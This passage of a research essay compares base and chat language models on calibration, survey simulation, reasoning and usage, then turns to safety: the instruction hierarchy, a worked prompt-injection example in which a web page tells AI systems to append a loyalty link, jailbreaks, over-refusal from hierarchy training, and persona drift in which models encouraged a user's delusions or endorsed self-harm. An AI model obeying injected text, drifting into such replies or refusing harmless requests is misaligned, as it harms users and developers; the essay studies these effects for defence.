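where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model gets the highest average reward by being right as often as possible and stating its true chance of being right. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, this reduced the calibration error from 0.37 under ordinary correctness training to 0.03. Poor calibration is therefore a common result of post-training, but not an inevitable one, and the evidence for an effect of the chat format itself is weak.

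### Standing in for survey respondents

To simulate the public, a model must reproduce disagreement. If 55% of people approve of a policy, a model that always answers "approve" gives the most common view but leaves out the other 45% of people.

Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, used GPT-3 to simulate participants in American election surveys. For each real participant, they wrote a short first-person description of characteristics such as age, race, ideology and party. The text broke off just before the name of the candidate the person had voted for, and GPT-3 gave a probability for each possible ending. Its predictions correlated with the actual votes at 0.90 for 2012, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020. Party identification made many of these votes easy to predict, and the predictions matched independents' votes less closely.

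The description is a good example of a prompt written for a base model because it has the model continue someone else's statement. But Argyle and colleagues didn't compare the base model with a chat model.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared base and instruction-trained models using 1,498 questions from American opinion polls. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Models trained on human feedback shifted towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthier people, and their answers reflected much less of the public's disagreement. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for example, assigned more than 99% probability to approval of Joe Biden. Both kinds of model answered through a completion interface, so the chat template can't explain the shift.

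Asking a chat model to play different people doesn't fully restore the variation. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer as thousands of survey participants. Its average ratings of political and social groups were close to the public's, but its answers varied less than the public's did. Results also changed when the researchers altered the wording slightly or repeated the work three months later.

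*SimBench* (2025) compares models on twenty datasets of human behaviour and opinion. A score of 100 means a model predicts the spread of human answers perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than treating every answer as equally likely. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored only about 41. It is a chat model, so scale and general ability can outweigh the disadvantages of post-training. Hu, Baumann and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-trained versions and found that the training improved predictions where most people agreed but made them worse where opinion was divided.

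This gives survey researchers a reason to prefer base models for divisive questions, if a strong enough one is available. Another option is to train a model for the purpose. In *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), Sorensen and colleagues found that standard post-training often made models worse at adjusting their range of answers to examples in the prompt. Training on many tasks with varied answers improved this ability.

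### Mathematics and the chat template

Changing the template alone can greatly change accuracy on mathematics problems. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) tested six instruction-trained models on 200 questions each. The prompts kept the same instruction and single worked example and differed only in the template, which for some models came with a system message.

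| Model | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.5% | 2.5% |

The template lowered accuracy every time, but for Qwen3-8B the difference was only one question. The largest drops probably reflect answer length more than mathematical ability. Each model could write only 50 tokens, and an answer counted only if it appeared in a particular format. A chat model that began by explaining its work could reach the token limit before giving the answer.

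Other results from Westerhoff and colleagues support this. On a set of 10,000 questions, Qwen3-32B scored 34.8% without a template and 51.4% with one when the worked example appeared as an earlier exchange in the conversation. The wording and grading also differed, but the template clearly hadn't removed the mathematical ability of a model that scored 1% with one templated prompt. Even without a template, raising the token limit from 50 to 1,024 increased Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the hardest questions from 5.6% to 37.0%.

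The test therefore shows that a template can badly distort a score when answers must be short, but not that people should avoid templates for mathematics. In the earlier work by Yun and colleagues, the template improved accuracy on word problems.

A chat template can make a base model perform worse. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math base models did best when given only the question. Their average score was about 60% higher than with the usual prompt of four solved examples, and adding a chat template lowered it. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba trained these models on questions joined directly to their answers. If so, a researcher who tests them with a template will underestimate the base models and overestimate what later training adds.

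### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Companies train reasoning models partly by having them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. This clearly makes a model more likely to solve a problem on its first try, but researchers disagree about whether it adds new abilities or makes the base model's existing abilities easier to draw out.

Much of the dispute concerns pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

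pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves an easy problem half the time and a hard one 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easy problem 95% of the time and never solves the hard one.

| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 47.5% | 50% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt but much worse with a hundred, because it has lost a rare way of solving the hard problem.

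Yue and colleagues (2025) reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with enough attempts. This held for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points after 128 attempts. Most of the solutions the trained models found were already fairly probable under the base models. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training mostly raises the probability of solutions the base models can already produce.

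Karan and Du (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Reasoning with Sampling*, where they tried to get better answers from a base model without training it. They sampled complete answers in proportion to a power of their original probability, p(answer)^α. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token choice separately.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of beginning with A and a 40% chance of beginning with B. A leads to six possible answers, each with a 10% chance, while B leads to only one. Squaring the probabilities of the first tokens raises A's chance to 69%, whereas squaring the probabilities of the complete answers raises B's chance to 73%, because B leads to the single most likely answer. A method that uses the probabilities of complete answers can therefore avoid a likely first step that leads only to less likely answers.

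For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this sampling method raised accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% scored by a version trained with reinforcement learning. On a programming test, the base model scored 57.3% with this method, and the reinforcement-learning version scored 53.7%. The method requires the model's probabilities and generates roughly nine times as many tokens, so a user couldn't reproduce it in an ordinary chat window.

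One criticism of the pass@k results is that a model can get the right answer by luck. Some competition problems have whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would have a 63% chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and found that the trained model kept its advantage at every number of attempts they tested. Another language model judged the reasoning, so its errors could have affected the results.

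Longer training may also produce abilities that short training doesn't. In *ProRL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. On some mathematics problems, the training mostly made the model more reliable at finding solutions the base model could already find.

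*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) reports a more controlled experiment. Yuan and colleagues taught a model invented functions that transform strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to apply two in a row. Afterwards, the model could combine more than two, which it hadn't practised. This looks like a new skill, although the model built it from functions it already knew.

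Both sides may be right about different kinds of training. Short training on familiar mathematics seems mainly to make good answers more reliable, while longer training or training on new combinations of skills can extend the model's abilities. No number of failures proves that a base model could never solve a problem, but a solution that appears once in a million attempts has little practical value. The base model's advantage at high k (many attempts per problem) matters mostly when users can generate many answers cheaply and check them automatically.

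### The evidence by ability

| Ability | Form that showed it better | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chess without written reasoning | Completion, for OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024 | Strong for the gap. Format and OpenAI's chess data both seem to have contributed. |
| Chess with written reasoning | Chat | Strong for the improvement over earlier chat models, but comparisons with completion use different models and rating scales. |
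| Naming an author | Unclear | Weak. The GPT-4 stories have no controls, though using text probabilities to choose among known authors works well. |
| Calibration of token probabilities or repeated answers | Base models | Fairly strong for an effect of training, weak for an effect of format. |
| Stating confidence as a percentage | Chat | Moderate. It often beats a chat model's own token probabilities, and suitable training improves it. |
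| Simulating divided public opinion | Base models, when the models are otherwise similar | Moderate. The effect comes mainly from training, and a stronger chat model may still do better. |
| Simulating answers on which most people agree | Instruction-trained models | Moderate, mainly from *SimBench*. |
| Short mathematics answers | No template, in six out of six models | Weak as evidence about ability, because of the 50-token limit. |
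| Solving a reasoning problem on the first attempt | Models trained with reinforcement learning | Strong, although special sampling can bring a base model close. |
| Solving a reasoning problem in at least one of many attempts | Often base models | Disputed. Lucky answers and the length of training affect the result. |

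## Did chat bring new uses of its own?

GPT-3 could do arithmetic in steps in 2020, but users had to know how to set up a scene in which a character explained the work. Most people would never have tried that. The case for chat is that it let hundreds of millions of people ask for what they wanted in ordinary words, and that some of them must have found uses the early experimenters missed. There is good evidence that assistants are easier to use than base models, although much of the improvement comes from their training, but it is harder to show which new uses resulted.

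### How OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions

OpenAI made its models much easier to use before it built ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. The training data included example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model. In the last stage, the reward model scored the language model's own answers to 31,000 prompts, and the researchers used the scores to train the language model further.

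If the reward model gives answers a and b the scores r_a and r_b, the predicted probability that a contractor prefers a is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_b − r_a)).

An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. The formula works like the one for chess ratings, but it rates answers instead of players.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, they preferred it 85% of the time. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour competing to find the best opening text for encouraging GPT-3 to follow instructions. GPT-3 did better with this text, but the contractors still preferred InstructGPT in 71% of comparisons.

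Most of the prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But the results were similar on prompts customers wrote for GPT-3. None of these models used a chat format, so the improvement came from training.

The preference for the small model also doesn't mean that it could do more. When a French prompt asked for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, the large GPT-3 model produced three more story assignments, while the large InstructGPT model began the story. An experienced user could probably have got GPT-3 to write the story by supplying the first sentence. The small model had 1.3 billion parameters, and Gwern estimates that writing out the steps starts to help with arithmetic only in much larger models. Someone who switched to the small model for its better answers might therefore have had less to discover.

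The training initially made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag (a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage), and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing some of the original pretraining into the last stage. The final model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still did worse on the other three.

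The researchers had to ask contractors to write the earliest prompts because customers didn't often send instructions to the regular GPT-3 models. Customers had presumably learned that plain requests worked badly, so they had little chance to find uses that require only asking. But the researchers also told contractors to skip any prompt whose purpose was very unclear, so a strange experiment that only its author understood was unlikely to influence the training.

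### How hard was prompting for non-experts?

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied ten people as they tried to build a tutorial chatbot by writing prompts. The participants used BotDesigner, a tool that let them check how the chatbot handled unexpected inputs. Four were professional programmers, three were amateurs and three had little or no programming experience, according to *Community Perspective*, an article about the work by the funder Schmidt Sciences.

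The participants explored prompts "opportunistically" but struggled to make steady progress. They also tended to write prompts as if they were instructing another person. This works poorly with a base model but is much less of a problem with a model trained to follow instructions.

The study is weaker evidence for chat than its title might suggest. Its participants were building a chatbot for other people to use, which is harder than getting one good answer for yourself, and no comparison group used a finished assistant. Someone who wants a reliable result from a modern chatbot may still have to test many prompts. But seven people who could program and three who mostly couldn't had this much trouble, so the general public would plausibly have discovered little with a blank completion box.

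### Why did ChatGPT spread?

The people who built ChatGPT did not think its model was much more capable than earlier ones. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an oral history from March 2023, Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the basic models behind ChatGPT had been on the API for almost a year. His colleague John Schulman thought ChatGPT differed in being more accessible.

Schulman gave a fuller explanation to Kara Manke of UC Berkeley. He said ChatGPT was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality and made things up somewhat less. He also thought that people showed each other how to use it and got ideas from what others were doing. OpenAI had tested the chat model on 30 or 40 friends and family members, who liked it but didn't rave about it. If ideas spread from user to user, a group that small could easily miss what a much larger one would find.

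The public response was far larger. Willison (2025) recalls that ChatGPT had a million users within five days, and MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cites estimates of 100 million after two months. Schulman's description of a Twitter feed full of ChatGPT screenshots fits his idea that users learned from each other.

These accounts come from people explaining their own success, and they can't be used to separate the effect of the chat window from the effects of the other changes. OpenAI had also trained the model further for dialogue, and ChatGPT was a free web page, whereas API customers paid by the token. A free completion page with an instruction-trained model might have spread widely too, though probably not as fast.

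OpenAI's decision to keep the product general may have mattered as much as the chat format, because a chatbot limited to one task, such as taking meeting notes, would have given users much less to discover. According to an account on techyes (2024), the team considered a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, and Schulman argued for keeping the focus broad.

### What people do with chatbots

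Companies now publish large surveys of how people use their chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming and self-expression each made up a relatively small share. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the sample was 1.5 million conversations, at a time when the service had 700 million weekly users.

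Use looks far less concentrated in Anthropic's surveys, which match conversations to a US list of occupational tasks. Much of the difference comes from how broad the categories are.

| Service and period | What the researchers counted | Share of use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Playground, by early 2022 | Three most common of ten kinds of prompt | 69% |
| ChatGPT, to mid-2025 | Three most common topics | Nearly 80% |
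| Claude.ai, August 2025 | Ten most common tasks | 23% |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | Ten most common tasks | 24% |
| Anthropic's API, November 2025 | Ten most common tasks | 32% |
| Claude.ai, February 2026 | Ten most common tasks | 19% |
| Claude chat and Cowork, spring 2026 | Three most common of more than 30 kinds of output | 43% |

The top row comes from the InstructGPT study, which drew on prompts from the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its API models. Generating text, answering open questions and brainstorming made up 69% of the prompts in one of the study's training sets. The study's categories differ from those in the ChatGPT study, and most Playground users had come off a waiting list. Still, most prompts already fell into a few broad kinds of task before ChatGPT existed, so the figure of nearly 80% is poor evidence that chat narrowed what people do.

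The fall on Claude.ai from 24% to 19% does not show that people there found more uses either. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) attributes part of it to coding work moving to the API through Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code splits a job into many small calls, which Anthropic's method labels as distinct tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that coding was still the top use in the sample, at 35%.

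Outside researchers mostly rely on *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which offered people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their conversations recorded. The researchers collected a million conversations and found that the prompts were more diverse than those in the other public collections they examined. The offer probably attracted people who wanted free use of a good model and put off people with something private to discuss.

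### Why surveys can miss a new use

A rare use can appear in a large sample and still go unreported. If one conversation in 100,000 involves some new use, a sample of 1.5 million would contain about 15 examples. But if the classifier labels them all "writing", readers can't tell from the published shares that they exist.

A smaller sample may contain no examples. With 100,000 conversations, the expected number is one, and the chance of none is about 37%.

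Sorting conversations by purpose can hide discoveries. A classifier that did this might have labelled the step-by-step arithmetic of 2020 as role-play or mathematics, and neither label would have shown what was new about it.

Researchers also remove odd conversations before they begin their analysis. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which studies how conversations go wrong, started with 1,039,785 WildChat transcripts and kept the 478,498 in English. It then excluded conversations that ended in an immediate refusal and those tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. This was sensible for a study of ordinary failures, but someone looking for new uses might want to start with the unclassifiable conversations.

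Grouping similar conversations without a fixed list of categories works better for this purpose. *WildVis* (2024) describes a tool that displays conversations as a map, so readers can notice clusters nobody had thought to name. In WildChat, one cluster consisted of requests for prompts for Midjourney, another company's image generator. Another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, had a cluster about chemistry. A use must be common enough to form a visible cluster, so the method would probably miss one that only a few people had tried.

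### Uses that grew up around chat

Writing Midjourney prompts is a good candidate for a use that users discovered themselves. People were using one company's text model to operate another company's image model, which OpenAI is unlikely to have planned in any detail. But a completion model could also write these prompts if the user started a list of them and let it continue. Chat made the request easier to think of and to share. It is also unclear from the cluster how many people had the idea independently, since one popular prompt could account for much of it.

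Companionship is a more familiar example, though the evidence that it began with chat is weaker. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that personal use of Claude's chat and Cowork products rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when requests for emotional support also increased. Someone who asks for support after a bad day isn't necessarily treating Claude as a companion, so these figures are only indirect evidence of companionship.

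People had also talked to fictional characters through GPT-3 in 2020. The later assistants were easier to access and gave more reliable replies, so chat probably made an existing use common. If even 1% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in 2025 had confided in it, that would have been seven million people.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, are more clearly a product of the assistant era. The original GPT-3 had no trained refusals to get past. WildChat contains enough jailbreak attempts that its tags include an adversarial category. This new use came from the training and the rules, not from the chat window where people tried it.

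ChatGPT is the clearest example of a company responding to how people used its models, and that use began in a completion interface. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman says that copywriting was the only category in which people had built a real business on GPT-3. But developers also liked to chat with the models in the Playground about all sorts of things. OpenAI saw demand for a better chatbot and used human feedback to tune a model for conversation.

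The InstructGPT study supports Altman's recollection. Its contractors labelled 8.4% of the Playground prompts as chat, more than they labelled as summarisation or classification. But OpenAI had the idea before these users did. Altman says the company had discussed building a chatbot before it opened the API, and the API's 2020 launch page advertised chatbots. The users provided evidence that people wanted a chatbot even when the available models weren't very good at chat.

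OpenAI did not act on that evidence immediately, and it badly underestimated the chatbot's appeal. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in a Forbes interview that Willison quotes that "none of us were that enamored by it". Forbes reported that the company shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on tools for particular fields, then returned to it in November when those tools failed to catch on internally. Altman recalls that most people at the company doubted the launch would go well.

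Coding agents belong in a different group because companies built and promoted them for coding. The growth of Claude Code is evidence of a successful product, and people had already used GPT-3 to write code. But users may find unplanned uses for a promoted product too. Some people have Claude Code write blog posts, for example. The median session for a blog post in Claude Code contains one human prompt, compared with 13 rounds of conversation for a post written in chat or Cowork. Usage data can't establish whether users thought of this before Anthropic did.

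### More people with fewer controls

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. No completion interface has had nearly as many. But each chat user can vary fewer things than a completion user can.

A simple model helps to weigh numbers of people against controls. If N people experiment, each makes t attempts, and each attempt has probability p of revealing a useful new application, then

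expected discoveries = N × t × p.

Suppose 10,000 people use a completion interface and make 100 attempts each. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, they would make 100 discoveries. Now suppose that one in a thousand ChatGPT users, or 1.2 million people, experiment and make 20 attempts each. They would make 240 discoveries if one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, but only 24 if one in a million does.

The numbers are invented, so we can't use them to judge which interface does better. But they show that a huge audience isn't enough to produce more discoveries if most people ask for the same few things or the format makes each attempt much less informative. The calculation also counts repeated discoveries as new, so it overstates how much chat users discover if they copy each other's prompts and get similar answers.

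In a chat window, p is zero for techniques that require control over the model's own text, however many users there are. N matters more for uses that depend on knowledge of a trade, an illness or a local language. A nurse or a farmer may know what is worth asking, but very few nurses or farmers were on OpenAI's waiting list in 2020. This is the strongest reason to think that chat has widened discovery, although their discoveries would tend to fall under "practical guidance" in the published surveys.

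None of these studies or usage reports measures how often people find new uses under either interface. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) comes closer, using WildChat to examine how people develop habits in talking to a chatbot. But it covers how people phrase their requests, and they can change their phrasing without finding a new use.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) studies users over time in records from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and a larger version of WildChat. Its cleaned WildChat data contain 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 encoded internet addresses, so at least 62% of the addresses appear only once. The data therefore show little about how most users learn. An address also isn't always one person. The later records contain huge spikes of activity, much of it not conversational, and the researchers avoided most of this by excluding conversations from September 2024 onwards.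 Some of that traffic may have come from people running programs through a free chat service, a use its makers hadn't advertised.

OpenAI has had better data for a comparison. The InstructGPT researchers had prompts that customers wrote for GPT-3 and prompts that customers wrote for instruction-trained models, both sent through the same completion interface. They could have estimated whether instruction training alone changed the rate of discovery by finding the earliest example of each kind of use in the two sets and adjusting for the number of users. Adding early ChatGPT conversations would have included the effect of chat, but mixed with the effects of ChatGPT being free and having many more users.

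## What do fixed roles do for safety?

The chat format limits where users can write, but it also lets a provider mark who wrote each part of the text. A base model doesn't get this information. Suppose a company puts its customer-service rules and a customer's question into one string and sends it to a base model. The model could continue the customer's question instead of writing the company's reply. If the customer contradicts the rules, the model has no policy about whose instructions to follow. It refuses a harmful request only when a refusal is a likely continuation of the document.

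Role labels mark which text came from the developer, the user or an outside source, and where the assistant's reply begins. Post-training then teaches the model to give each source a different level of authority.

### The instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed the ranking that OpenAI later built on. They argued that models often gave a developer's instructions the same priority as text from users and strangers, even though the chat format already labelled them separately. They compared this to a computer that runs every program with full access to the system.

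Their ranking put the system message first, the user's messages second and the output of tools, such as web search results, last. A lower-ranked instruction is "aligned" if it fits the purpose of the higher-ranked ones, so a car-sales assistant should agree to speak Spanish if a user asks. An instruction is "misaligned" if it opposes that purpose or has nothing to do with it. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction, or refuse if it can't proceed otherwise.

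The researchers taught this to GPT-3.5 Turbo with two kinds of examples. For aligned instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come at the top level. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text.

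Robustness to attacks rose by as much as 63% on the main tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data. The comparison model had similar training without the hierarchy examples, so the gains came from training on those examples rather than from the role labels. A system message that only explained the hierarchy worked far less well.

The trained model also became more likely to refuse some harmless requests, such as questions about its system message and prompts that looked like attacks. These cases were deliberately difficult, and Wallace and colleagues didn't expect a noticeable effect on ordinary use.

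### Levels of authority in the Model Spec

OpenAI's public *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. The December 2025 version, as summarised in UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, has four levels of authority, which are, from highest to lowest, root, system, developer and user. The October 2025 edition also describes guideline-level defaults, which developers and users can override.

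Neither developers nor users can change the rules at the root and system levels, but the lower levels give them some freedom. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the assistant should generally make fun of a user who asks it to, because the request outranks the default against abuse. The assistant should refuse a request for help with a bomb, because it conflicts with a fixed rule.

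OpenAI revised the document again on 29 October 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the new version organises its guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, and drops most of the detailed style advice.

### A conflict between three sources

Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant and tells it to recommend only hotels that the company sells. A user asks for two hotels in Lisbon, one of them sold by a rival, and wants the answer in Spanish. The assistant finds a web page with room prices. The page also contains a line instructing AI systems to end their replies with a link to a hotel's loyalty scheme.

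Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give a formula for such cases. Let B_0 be the set of all possible replies, and let C_i be the replies that satisfy the instructions of role i, starting with the highest. Then

B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i if at least one reply remains, and B_i = B_(i−1) otherwise.

The system rules exclude unsafe replies, and the developer's rule excludes replies that recommend a rival's hotel. No remaining reply recommends one, so the assistant ignores the user's request for a rival hotel but can still answer in Spanish. Read literally, though, the formula puts the user's instructions into one set, so the conflict over hotels would make the assistant ignore the request for Spanish too. The formula gives the sensible result only if the assistant considers each instruction separately.

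The link to the loyalty scheme doesn't conflict with anything, so the formula would let the web page add it to the reply. A further rule prevents this. The first Model Spec, as thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes it, told models to treat instructions inside quoted text, attached files and tool outputs as information by default. The assistant can therefore use the page's prices but should leave out the link. It would answer in Spanish, recommend a hotel that the company sells and explain that it can't recommend one from a rival.

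Wallace and colleagues used a blunter rule, training their model never to follow instructions it found while browsing. That works for the loyalty link, but less well when a user finds an installation guide online and asks the assistant to carry out the steps. The authority then comes from the user, so the assistant has to understand what the user wanted from the page.

### Newer training results

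Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning on simple tasks. For example, a higher-ranked message might require the word "kiwi" in every reply, while an attacking model wrote a lower-ranked message designed to make the assistant break that rule. A short program checked the reply. Keeping the tasks simple helped ensure that the model was rewarded for resolving the conflict rather than for solving a hard problem.

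| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Success rate of paid human attackers | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Resistance to OpenAI's fixed set of injected instructions | 44% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Win rate against OpenAI's o1 in chat | 71% | 66% |
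| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The trained model was still vulnerable despite its perfect score on injected instructions. When Guo and colleagues kept the model fixed and continued training an attacker against it, the attacker succeeded more and more often.

The last two rows suggest that performance in ordinary conversation fell slightly, while scientific knowledge was unaffected. The drop would have been larger without training examples in which a harmless request looked forbidden and refusing counted as a failure. Leaving these out raised average robustness to attacks slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but lowered a helpfulness score from 77.3% to 61.3%, so a developer who looked only at robustness would choose the less useful model.

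Other researchers are trying to teach models finer distinctions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and treats some violations as more serious than others. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds its examples from pairs of competing text-processing instructions. It runs a small program for each instruction to produce the preferred and the rejected answer, so people don't have to write the answers.

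### The assistant as a trained character

The hierarchy determines whose instructions the assistant should follow, but safety also depends on how the assistant behaves when no instruction applies. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have studied the assistant as a character that the model learns to play.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model answer the same questions while playing each of 275 characters, such as a lawyer, a ghost and a bard. For each character, they averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces text. They then subtracted the average for all the characters from the average for the ordinary assistant. They call the resulting direction in the model's activation space the assistant axis.

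A model's position along this axis measures how closely its current behaviour resembles its usual assistant character. When the researchers pushed models away from the assistant end, they more readily claimed to be other characters, including humans with invented names and birthplaces. Pushing the models further often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

The models could also drift without such a push. The researchers had other chat models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the assistant role when discussing coding and writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. In one case, Qwen encouraged a simulated user's delusions and dismissed the family's concern. In another, Llama failed to recognise that a simulated user was in serious danger and endorsed the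 user's wish to leave the world behind.

These conversations used the normal roles throughout, so a correctly labelled assistant turn doesn't guarantee the usual assistant character. A character's distance from the assistant only partly predicts harmful answers. The researchers asked Qwen to play a character and then asked it a harmful question. Qwen gave harmful answers more often when the character was further from the assistant (a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). But "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave harmful answers more often.

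### What it costs to hold the model in character

Lu and colleagues limited the drift with a method called activation capping. If h is the model's internal state, v is the assistant direction, with length 1, and τ is the minimum allowed position along it, the method replaces h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position. If the minimum is 5 and the current position is 3, the method moves the state two units towards the assistant. If the position is already 7, the method leaves the state unchanged. The researchers applied this at several layers of Qwen and Llama.

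Capping reduced harmful responses to prompts that asked for a harmful character by nearly 60%. The original rates across the three models ranged from 65% to 89%, so a reduction of that size would still leave roughly 26% to 35% of responses harmful. The method caused no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the best settings using the same kinds of tests, so the balance between safety and ability may be somewhat worse on new tests.

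None of the four tests measured fiction or variety, which capping seems most likely to harm. Requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant role, and a model may need to move away from it somewhat to write in a convincing voice. Capping might therefore make a model less useful to a novelist in ways that these tests couldn't detect, though it would make little difference to someone who wants help with a tax form.

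### Persona selection and dependence on format

The simulator view that janus described in 2022 fits these results. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) support it with newer evidence in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their version, post-training mainly selects and refines one of the model's many characters.

Some of that evidence comes from training models to write insecure code. Such models can become hostile in unrelated conversations, perhaps because someone who secretly inserts security flaws is likely to be malicious in other ways. When the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, the code is essentially the same but no longer implies a malicious author, and the broader hostility doesn't appear.

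The assistant axis also seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. When Lu and colleagues pushed two base models in the assistant's direction, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. In its *persona selection model*, a summary of the work, Anthropic is confident that the theory describes an important part of how assistants behave but less sure that it is complete or will continue to hold.

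If post-training refines one character in one kind of document, the character may be weaker in other kinds. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, without using chat formatting, for a poem about cats. Claude continued the text as part of a computer file instead of writing a poem. Many chat-trained models do answer plain instructions without chat formatting, so the strength of this effect varies.

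Safety behaviour that a model learns in one format does not always carry over to others.

Some effects of post-training carry over to text outside the assistant's turn. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of an unformatted document about making a biological weapon, it always changed the subject. In another test, a user's message said that a coin flip would decide whether Claude got a harmless task or a harmful one, and stopped just before the result. When Claude continued the message, it wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across variants of this test, its base model gave both results roughly equal probability.

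One way to make safety less dependent on format is to start working on it before the model learns any chat roles. Marks and colleagues describe work by Tice and colleagues (2026), who added more descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data. Assistants later trained from these models behaved better, while adding descriptions of malign AI systems had the opposite effect. This is promising, but the improvement was in finished assistants, so comparing the same models in several formats would be a more direct test of whether safety depends less on format.

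### Do roles also remove harmless uses?

Roles are most clearly useful when an assistant reads text from strangers and can act on someone's behalf. For example, an assistant that can read and send email shouldn't treat a sentence in an incoming message as having the user's authority. Role labels mark this difference, and training makes the model act on it.

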